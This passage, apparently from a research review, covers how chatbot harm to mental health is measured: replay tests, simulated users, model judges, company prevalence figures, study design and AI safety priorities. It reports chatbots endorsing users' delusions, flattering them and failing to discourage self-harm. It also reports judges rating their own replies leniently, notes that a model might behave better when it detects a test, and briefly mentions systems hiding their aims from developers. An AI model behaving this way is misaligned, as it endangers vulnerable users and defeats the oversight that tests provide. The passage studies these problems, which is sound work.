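GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the team ran it again. This is partly because a model given a second try at its worst moments will usually do better by chance. Moore and colleagues add that the replay left out features of the real service, such as memory of earlier chats. The fairest measure of progress is therefore the fall from GPT-4o's 50.3% to GPT-5.4's 15.6%, both measured by replay.

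Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment or showed similar relationship-building behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, produced little delusional content but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer generations of models since these tests.

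When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the chat history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional content with more history, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history made GPT-5.2 safer. Lee's delusion had become flagrant by turn 116, which may have made it easier to recognise than a delusion in a real person's more muddled chats. The two teams also tested different versions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

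Developers use replays too. Nicholls and colleagues note that Anthropic has described a similar technique, called prefilling, in its safety evaluations. A company can do this with far more conversations than outsiders can obtain. Some outside tests are not fully independent of the industry. OpenAI and Google helped to fund *DelusionEval*. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings in the audit of nine chatbots, and one of that audit's lead authors works there. The audit did not include Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

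### Do simulated users behave like ill people?

Clinicians have given simulated users mixed reviews. In the audit of nine chatbots, doctors rated the users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism. In the early version of VERA-MH, clinicians gave the simulated users 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. Clinicians often marked down the users' communication because it was repetitive. The team has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already written.

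A more serious problem was that the simulated users did not conceal their suicidal thoughts as instructed. Some were supposed only to hint at these thoughts and others to state them openly, but the clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who only hint are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a test that includes too few of them will be too easy.

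Realism ratings are also hard to interpret because, as Belli and colleagues point out, clinicians are most familiar with therapy sessions, and people tend to write to chatbots more directly. The simulated users in both projects were adults or had no stated age. VERA-MH's early version deliberately excluded anyone under 18, although teenagers are among the users people worry about most.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make simulated patients more lifelike by drawing on 516 published psychotherapy cases. Each patient has a map of how thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another. For instance, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which increases isolation and then anxiety. Some links stay hidden until the conversation touches on them. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic, on average,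 than those from earlier simulators. But the published cases describe people who had reached a therapist, so the simulated patients may not represent the many chatbot users who never see one.

Simulation may also make the best models look better than they are. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with a simulated user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4's rate on real transcripts was higher, at 15.6%, though the two tests measured different things and the real transcripts were chosen because they were bad cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also more dismissive than GPT-5.5. A test that measured only safety would miss this difference, and a user who feels dismissed may switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

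### Can one model judge another?

Automated judges agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but this is less reassuring when clinicians often disagree. In the audit of nine chatbots, the correlation was 0.49 between the judge's scores and a doctor's, and 0.41 between two doctors' scores, where 1 would be perfect. The doctors therefore had no clear shared standard for the judge to match. Of the 27 doctors, 17 did not give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist.

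VERA-MH did better by training its clinicians and asking narrower questions. Agreement was 0.77 among clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view, on a scale where 0 is chance. Belli and colleagues say it also helped to ask the questions one at a time, with each answer determining the next. The judges still missed 15% to 23% of the cases where most clinicians chose "high potential for harm". When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between that rating and "best practice". All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so outside clinicians might agree less.

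Models used as judges can also favour their own replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models score conversations that included their own, and each scored its own replies more leniently than the other judges did. They found no general leniency towards models from the same company. Because Claude models had played both the user and the judge, the team retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score worsened from 1.02 to 1.90, which was still better than any rival's original score, but the team did not retest the rivals this way.

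Agreement with clinicians also does not prove that the rubric rewards the right behaviour. VERA-MH rates failing to offer a crisis line as potentially very harmful, although none of the adults in the interviews that Zuromski and colleagues cite reported using one. Clinicians may still be right to want chatbots to offer a crisis line, but the rubric relies on a benefit that researchers have not yet measured.

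### Tests that differ from real use

A model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but a model could detect a test without writing that it had. Moore and colleagues worry that their privacy software may have provided a clue, because it replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. Developers could also train a model to do well with VERA-MH's 100 characters, because the descriptions are public.

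Most tests also connect to the model directly through a programming interface. The apps people use can add standing instructions, memory and separate safety filters, which may make replies better or worse. Researchers almost never test the apps, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) set out to compare them with direct access to the model.

### Do better scores mean less harm?

Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether VERA-MH scores predict what happens to users. The same is true of the other tests. Stamatis and colleagues came closest to linking test results to what happens to users by combining standard tests of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, with an audit of 20,000 real conversations. Four of that paper's six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

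Ash produced less harmful content than six general-purpose models in one standard test. In an audit of real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that Ash's separate warning system had missed. Ash itself had given crisis information in 77 of them. This suggests its good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, but the audit did not compare Ash with another chatbot in real use. It checked what Ash wrote but did not check whether users sought help or recovered.

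Trials that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot can test whether its behaviour affects users' health. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer versions made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their mental health after a month. Someone using a rubric that penalised warmth would have correctly predicted the attachment, but might have wrongly concluded that the warmer versions worsened mental health. Most participants were not ill, however, and warmth could affect someone with psychosis quite differently.

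To validate a test, researchers could randomly assign consenting users to one of two chatbots that are both considered acceptable but score differently on the test, then compare users' symptoms, sleep and use of care over several months. Psychosis and suicide are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. For those outcomes, researchers could compare health records before and after a company replaces a low-scoring model with a high-scoring one, if the company shared the dates and enough information about who had used the chatbot.

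## How could harm be measured in users and whole populations?

Questionnaires can track one person's mood, and software can count troubling conversations among millions of people, but neither is enough to show that a chatbot or a feed caused the trouble. To study an illness as rare as psychosis, researchers would need to compare at least tens of thousands of people. Companies and health services hold most of the records needed for this.

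### Questionnaires and repeated phone surveys

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial answered eight questions about loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and their score was the average (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, measures how often a person has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks and gives a total from 0 to 27. Doctors usually look further into scores of 10 or more.

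Dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure. The trial's scale comes from research on dependence between people, and a question that identifies an unhealthy attachment to a partner may mean something else when it is asked about a chatbot. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not measure any attachment that formed before then.

Scores can mislead when people drop out. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited for one trial completed it. If the people who were getting worse tended to leave, the scores of those who stayed would make the whole group look healthier than it was.

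Scores also drift back towards normal by themselves. In the trial, people who started with little social contact tended to gain a little over the month, even though they tended to use ChatGPT slightly more and heavier users tended to lose contact. Phang and colleagues suggest that the gain may be regression to the mean. Someone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually quiet week will probably score closer to their usual level next time, whatever they do in between. A comparison group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

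Researchers can survey people on their phones several times a day, rather than once or twice in total, and compare each person's answers with that same person's answers at other times. Beyens and colleagues did this for a week with 63 Dutch adolescents in a 2020 study in *Scientific Reports*. Of these teenagers, 46% tended to feel better when they browsed social media, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt about the same. An average over the whole group would have hidden the 10%. Each teenager completed only about 34 surveys, so some of these differences could be due to chance. A bad mood might also lead to browsing, rather than the reverse.

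### Usage logs and self-reported screen time

Most surveys ask people how long they spend on an app, but people estimate this poorly because they forget brief checks and struggle to add up dozens of short sessions. In a 2021 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.38 between self-reported and device-recorded use.

If these errors were random, they would mostly make real associations look weaker, but they can create false ones if unhappy people misreport their use differently from others. Suppose two students each spend two hours a day on Instagram, but the unhappier one feels guilty about it and reports three. A survey of many such pairs would find that unhappy students use Instagram more, although both groups use it equally.

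Usage logs avoid this problem and can reveal small groups of unusual users. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of things like loneliness, affection and dependence, without anyone reading the conversations. They focused on "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice feature on at least one day. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half their conversations.

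When the researchers followed power users' logs over time, emotional content stayed stable or declined for most users but increased for a small group. The chatbot might have caused the increase, or something might have gone wrong in these users' lives. OpenAI had too little information about them to tell.

Comparing the logs with the trial shows that logs can mislead. In ordinary use, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

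The team also surveyed 4,076 users about how they saw ChatGPT. Users who called it a friend tended to have more emotional conversations in the logs, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure something real. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, even though the advanced voice feature was at first available only on phones.

### What companies have counted

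The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University. The shares therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. OpenAI called the shares initial estimates that could change materially as its methods improved.

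OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new percentages. The company has since released its first report on teenagers' use, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential".

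About 0.076% of conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a claim about a government plot. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

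These figures mostly describe what could happen to a user. In 0.048% of conversations, the classifiers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as having acted on it. The researchers think the true rate is higher, because people may act on a false belief without returning to tell Claude. To protect privacy, they analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether one person had returned to the same delusion in many conversations.

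User ratings would be a poor substitute for such counts, because conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

### False alarms when a condition is rare

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. For example, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% wrongly flags 0.1% of users who show no signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than the entire 0.07% that OpenAI reported.

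If 700 of a million users show signs, a detector that catches 80% of them (its sensitivity) correctly flags 560. If it also flags 999 of the other 999,300 users, nearly two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

OpenAI's software must have done better than this, unless the company corrected its total for false alarms, because a detector with 99.9% specificity would flag about 0.1% of users even if none showed signs. OpenAI published neither its specificity nor its sensitivity, though it acknowledged in a footnote that false alarms are a problem when a condition is rare. If both rates were known, a standard formula would give the true share:

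true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The table applies the formula to OpenAI's 0.07%, assuming that this is the uncorrected share and that sensitivity is 80%.

| Assumed specificity | True share of users | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.088% | 700,000 |
| 99.97% | 0.050% | 400,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0 |

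A difference of 0.02 percentage points in specificity changes the estimate from 400,000 people to 200,000. We therefore can't use OpenAI's figure to estimate even roughly how many users had these symptoms.

The company could check for false alarms fairly easily by asking clinicians to review a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to check for because reviewers would have to read thousands of unflagged conversations to find a handful. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer people but flag more conversations, and staff may already have too many to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up.

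Anthropic's classifiers face the same difficulty. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but an error of one level can mean that a moderate case is rated severe. If 1% of conversations are really moderate and the classifiers rate one in 20 of these as severe, those errors alone would make up 0.05% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

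### Users, conversations and patients

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things. OpenAI counted users who wrote something that suggested mental illness, while Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, including by making up facts for a user who was mentally well. The people and subjects also differ, since about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development.

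Shares of users and shares of messages can't be compared. If a person sends 100 messages in a week and one is alarming, that person counts as an affected user, but only 1% of their messages count as alarming. The definitions also differ in OpenAI's suicide figures, where the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts but the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

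The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period measured. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the share over a year could range from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to about 3.6%, if they are different people every week. Longer conversations are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 63% of those with 100.

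Hospital studies use yet another denominator. At Vanderbilt, for example, 61% of the 28 patients whose notes described harmful chatbot use were in a first episode. This doesn't mean that 61% of first episodes involve a chatbot.

### How many users would become ill anyway?

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of how often adults aged 18 to 64 develop psychosis. The average was 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% range of 22.0 to 31.7. OpenAI's February 2026 update put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If they had the average risk and ChatGPT did not change it, the expected number of new cases would be:

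900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 240,000 a year

With the 1.2 billion users the company now reports, the number would be about 320,000.

These figures are rough because four-fifths of the studies Jongsma and colleagues found came from Europe, rates varied enormously between studies, and many ChatGPT users are outside the age range. Schizophrenia rates were also about 2.5 times as high in studies that used population registers as in studies that counted people contacting a service for the first time. A careless choice of base rate could therefore make a large effect appear or disappear.

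The calculation also helps to interpret OpenAI's 0.07%, which is 630,000 of 900 million users. Among that many users, 240,000 new cases a year is about 4,600 a week, so very few of the people flagged in a given week can have just fallen ill. Most must have been ill already, had milder or different problems, or been flagged by mistake.

A large base rate can hide serious harm. If ChatGPT raised every user's risk of psychosis by 10%, it would cause 24,000 extra cases a year, but no single clinic would notice. A clinic that normally sees 100 new psychosis patients a year would see 110, and chance alone often changes the number by that much. Researchers would need records covering about 6 million adults to detect a 10% rise reliably by comparing one year with the next, even if all of those adults used the chatbot.

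### How many people does a study need?

For a trial that compares two groups' average scores, a simple rule gives the number of people needed:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The rule gives a trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, using the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because d is squared, halving the effect size quadruples the number of people the trial needs.

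| Effect size | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

The French trial of personal conversations with AI had 12,365 participants, almost enough to detect an effect of 0.05. Most chatbot trials are far smaller. Adjusting for participants' starting scores can reduce the number needed, by about half if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. Dropout increases the number researchers have to recruit. At the dropout rate in the MIT and OpenAI trial, they would have to recruit about 16,600 people per group to finish with 6,400.

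Trials of rare illnesses need many more people. If a chatbot doubled the risk of psychosis from 27 to 54 cases per 100,000 people a year, a year-long trial would need about 87,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase. For a 20% increase, it would need about 1.6 million in each group. University researchers could hardly recruit that many volunteers, but a company with a billion users routinely changes its product for groups of that size.

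### Designs that could show cause

Companies often release a new model to some users before others. Researchers can treat such a release as a natural experiment by comparing how each group's health changes. Suppose emergency visits for mania rise from 50 to 56 per million people in regions that get a new model early, and from 50 to 53 in regions still waiting for it. Judging by the waiting regions, three of the six extra visits would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is three per million. Researchers usually assume that the two sets of regions would have changed by the same amount without the early release, which is a much safer assumption if the company chose the order at random.

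OpenAI began withdrawing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of release, so there was little time for anyone to become ill, see a doctor and receive a diagnosis. Releasing an update to different regions several months apart would be much more informative.

A company could also randomly withhold one feature, such as memory across conversations, from a small share of users and follow both groups. The main obstacle is consent. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week without telling them. The effects on what people wrote were tiny, at most about 0.02 standard deviations, but many people were furious when the results appeared in 2014. Phang and colleagues argue that companies should tell users about experiments on emotional well-being and let them opt in. People who opt in may be unusually healthy or cautious, so the results might not apply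 to everyone.

Both designs need a good measure of health. Asking a million people to fill in questionnaires is expensive, and someone in a psychotic episode is unlikely to reply. Researchers could instead link consenting users' logs to their health records, which include hospital admissions, prescriptions and deaths. Countries such as Denmark already have national registers that make this possible. But the records miss people who never see a doctor, and more than one person may use an account.

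For the rarest outcomes, a case-control study is more practical than a trial because it starts with people who are already ill. Researchers might take 200 people with a first psychotic episode and 200 similar people without one, then compare their chatbot use over the previous six months. Suppose 60 of the patients and 30 of the others had used a chatbot heavily. The odds of heavy use would be 60 to 140 among the patients and 30 to 170 among the others, giving an odds ratio of about 2.4.

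Early psychosis can itself lead to heavy chatbot use, so researchers would have to establish when the first symptoms appeared and count only the use before then. They should also measure use from logs, because patients looking for an explanation of their illness may remember their conversations more clearly than healthy people do.

### Reporting suspected side effects

Drug trials are also too small to detect very rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a medicine goes on sale. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors and patients can report any suspected reaction without proving that the medicine caused it. Analysts then look for reactions that appear unusually often in reports about one drug.

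A similar system for chatbots could compare products. Suppose 6% of reports about one chatbot mention delusions (60 of 1,000), compared with 2% of reports about all the others (200 of 10,000). The ratio of these shares is three. For medicines, analysts commonly treat a ratio of two or more as a signal worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the difference passes a statistical test.

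A signal of this kind doesn't measure risk, because most people who have a side effect never report it, nobody knows exactly how many people were exposed, and news stories can produce a rush of reports. The 185 accounts of chatbot harm that the support group collected have the same limitations. Chatbots also change more often than pills, sometimes without a new name. A useful report would have to record the date, the model version and whether memory was on, and ideally include the conversation itself.

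### Who can see the data?

Outside researchers can rarely check a company's figures because they don't have the logs. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets them request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. A national regulator reviews each application and, if it approves, orders the platform to provide the data. Detailed rules for these requests came into force in October 2025.

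The law could, for example, let researchers study what TikTok recommended to teenagers before and after a change to its algorithm, instead of relying on test accounts. It is less suited to chatbots, because it may not cover private conversations with a companion chatbot, though a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. Companies can also ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The law gives researchers a simpler way to get public posts, but platforms have not always cooperated. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

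The strongest objection to wider access is privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and they did not write those messages for academics to read. Removing names is often not enough to keep users anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million web searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A long conversation about someone's marriage, job and illness would be much easier to trace. If users thought strangers might read their messages, some might stop confiding in a chatbot that was helping them.

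Researchers can reduce the risk to users' privacy by sending their code to a secure system that keeps the conversations and returns only totals. OpenAI and Anthropic used automated methods partly for this reason. But nobody can then reread a puzzling conversation to see whether the software misunderstood it, and this check matters most when counting rare cases. As a compromise, researchers could automate the main analysis and ask a small number of users to let clinicians read their conversations, although people may be least able to give meaningful consent during a psychotic episode.

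## Why do these harms get less attention than other AI risks?

The press, courts and legislators give a great deal of attention to mental health harms, but the organisations that set priorities in AI safety give them much less space than biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The main reason is probably that people in AI safety rank risks by how bad the worst case could be. Weak evidence, divided expertise and commercial incentives also contribute.

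### How much attention different institutions pay

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with help from more than 100 experts, reviews the risks of general-purpose AI. It has about seven pages on cyberattacks, seven on biological and chemical risks and eight on loss of control. Mental health and emotional dependence get two or three pages, in a chapter on human autonomy that also covers weaker critical thinking and excessive trust in automated advice. The report's scope partly explains the difference. The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks that arise from the most advanced AI, and it dropped subjects such as bias and copyright that the 2025 edition had covered. Recommendation feeds are outside the report's scope because they are not general-purpose AI.

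AI companies' safety frameworks are narrower still. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangers the company measures most closely before releasing a model: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It lists five more subjects for research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. None of the eight concerns mental health. OpenAI promises not to release a model that crosses one of its danger thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards, but the framework contains no such promise about a model that worsens delusions.

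OpenAI reserves this framework for "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm to mental health could be that large, since a 10% rise in psychosis among ChatGPT's users would mean about 24,000 extra cases a year. But OpenAI also requires that people would feel the harm immediately or that nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it. Extra cases of psychosis would appear over months, and the company could withdraw the model. The framework is also about capabilities, whereas sycophancy is a tendency, and a weak model can flatter people as easily as a strong one.

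A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with Californian and European Union law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One of its examples of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths. If 60 people died by suicide after 60 separate conversations, their deaths would probably count as 60 incidents, each too small to fit that example. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation, the category that seems closest to mental health, mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach to it exploratory. By contrast, the EU's law on online platforms counts serious harm to mental well-being as a "systemic risk".

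Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar list: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that does AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic (2026) describes its equivalent policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. These documents cover only part of each company's safety work. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms that are less severe, and it has long tested how its models respond to users who mention suicide.

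The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines dozens of published lists of AI risks, sorts them into seven domains, none of them devoted to mental health. Emotional dependence appears under "overreliance and unsafe use", part of the domain on how people interact with computers. According to *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), earlier classifications often made psychological risks a subcategory, which led to their under-representation. But how a list is arranged is weak evidence of neglect, because the repository also puts weapons and cyberattacks in a subcategory, and they get plenty of attention.

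Research funding is harder to compare. OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for outside research on AI and mental health in 2025, compared with $10 million for research on keeping superhuman AI safe in 2023. These are only two programmes at one company, and governments and charities may divide their money differently. But Sameer Pujari, who leads the World Health Organization's work on AI, said in WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) that the adoption of AI "has far outstripped investment in understanding its impact on mental health".

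These harms get a lot of attention outside AI safety. Families have sued chatbot companies, several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and Congress has held hearings. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein told a Senate committee that technology was changing much faster than research, but that lawmakers did not need to wait for long-term studies before acting (Prinstein, 2025).

### What the press reports

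Press coverage is heavy but concentrates on deaths. For the Canadian study *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports linking a particular person's psychiatric crisis to a chatbot. They kept 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, which covered 36 cases. Two people read each article and recorded what it reported. The totals in the table vary because they could not classify every article on every point.

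| What the article contained | Articles |
|---|---|
| A death of any kind | 40 of 61 |
| A death by suicide as the main outcome | 35 of 61 |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the main evidence | 34 of 61 |
| Police or medical documents as the main evidence | 1 of 61 |
| "Alleged" as the main wording about cause | 33 of 61 |
| "Caused" as the main wording about cause | 5 of 61 |
| Another possible explanation for the crisis | 4 of 71 |
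| Details of where to get help | 18 of 71 |

A death featured in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 articles about adults.

These are counts of articles, so a single death that many newspapers covered appears many times. The search terms also included "suicide", "psychosis" and "hospitalization", which made severe cases easier to find than mild ones. The study therefore can't show what share of harmed users die. Chung and colleagues also did not try to verify any of the cases.

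Reporters used "alleged" far more often than "caused" when describing a chatbot's role in the harm, although Chung and colleagues had expected many of them to overstate the evidence that chatbots were the cause. But reporters seldom told readers what else might explain a crisis, and in more than half of the articles they didn't say whether the person had a history of mental illness. A word such as "alleged" may do little to correct the impression left by a long quotation from a disturbing chat log.

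Lawsuits probably shape what reporters cover. Of the 45 articles the team could classify on this point, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A family can sue over a death, and the lawsuit gives reporters documents to quote. People don't sue over seeing their friends less often, although the French trial suggests this kind of harm could affect many more people.

### Harm that is hard to trace

A small rise in loneliness among a billion people is harder to detect than a cyberattack on a hospital, which happens at a known time and leaves evidence in the hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace to its source.

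This can explain a delay, but not why some similar harms get more attention. Bengio and colleagues devote a separate five-page chapter to AI's effects on jobs, which are also spread thinly and hard to attribute. A doctor usually can't prove that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer either, but researchers established the link partly by following about 40,000 British doctors for years, and smoking became a public health priority.

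Weak evidence is a better defence of giving these harms little attention, but only if they are much smaller or easier to reverse than other AI risks. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. But several AI companies acted on weaker grounds in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody can rule out that chatbots worsen psychosis either, and case reports describe how they might.

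People may also overlook a chatbot's role because the person it harmed was already ill. If a man with bipolar disorder becomes manic after a week of talking to ChatGPT, his disorder is the obvious explanation. Clinicians who don't ask about chatbot use will miss some cases in which the chatbot made an illness worse. Prior illness is often the right explanation, and a researcher who ignored it would exaggerate the harm. But it doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed, and a risk to a vulnerable minority can still justify precautions, just as food companies label products that contain peanuts although most people can eat them safely.

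Reporters show little sign of making this mistake, as they rarely mention other explanations. It is more likely to affect medical records, which researchers need in order to count cases.

### Divided expertise and company incentives

Harm from chatbots doesn't clearly belong to any one profession. Psychiatrists examine patients but may never see their chat logs, while AI safety researchers may have thousands of chat logs but no diagnoses. Regulators have more experience with social media feeds than with private conversations.

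Jake Linardon and 19 co-authors made a similar complaint about AI in mental health care in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in July 2026. They described research as fragmented, standards as inconsistent and safeguards as "largely absent", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). They called for trials that compare AI tools with one another and for standard safety tests.

However, some of the best studies already cross these boundaries. The audit of nine chatbots used simulated patients written by psychiatrists and testing software from Anthropic. MIT researchers ran their four-week trial with OpenAI. Poor cooperation may be as much a result of neglect as a cause of it. AI safety organisations hire biologists to study biological weapons because they consider that risk important, and they could hire psychiatrists to study mental health harms for the same reason.

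Companies have the best data on these harms, but they also have a reason not to study them closely. Users tend to prefer sycophantic replies, so a company that made its chatbot less flattering might lose customers to a competitor. By comparison, a company whose chatbot refuses to help make a pathogen loses almost no customers.

Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily published some of the only large-scale figures on troubling conversations. Lawsuits and bad publicity also give companies a financial reason to reduce harm. And profit motives don't explain why independent academics and governments wrote so little about mental health in their lists of AI risks.

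### Ranking risks by the worst case

Safety researchers have a serious argument for concentrating on catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an expected toll of one million. Reducing that chance by a tenth would save 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than the number of deaths anyone has linked to chatbots.

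Society can also correct mistakes that harm mental health, at least in part. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. It might be too late to correct a mistake once a pandemic has begun or people have lost control of a very capable AI system. Psychiatrists, courts and health services already deal with mental illness, but few people know how to control an AI system more capable than they are, so one more researcher may achieve more by working on control. OpenAI briefly gives this reasoning in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*, explaining that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

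None of this implies that depression or suicide is unimportant. But the calculation depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure. If the chance of the pandemic were one in a million, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. The argument also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money, and often they don't. A child psychiatrist who studies chatbots probably wouldn't have worked on pandemics otherwise.

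People who care only about catastrophes also have a reason to study harm to mental health. Many fear that developers will train a powerful AI system to pursue the wrong objective and that tests will not reveal the problem. A mild version of this has already happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI trained it partly on users' approval, and it did well in the company's automated tests. Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement are an older example of software that optimises a poor substitute for what people need.

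Bengio and colleagues write that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly on standard tests to more reliable models. If developers can't detect a flattering chatbot before release, they may have even more trouble with a system that can hide its aims.

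This argument has limits. A chatbot can flatter its user without scheming, so a fix for flattery might not work on a model that deliberately deceives its developers. Safety researchers could also study sycophancy in settings unrelated to mental health, such as programming. But they would see less of it there, since Anthropic's researchers found that potentially distorting conversations were far more common when the subject was relationships than when it was software.

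The worst-case argument is a good reason for specialists in catastrophic risk to spend most of their time on catastrophes, but not for a company with more than a billion users to leave mental health out of its rules for deciding whether to release a model. A test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users costs about $220 to run, so including one would take almost nothing away from work on pandemics.

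### Signs of change

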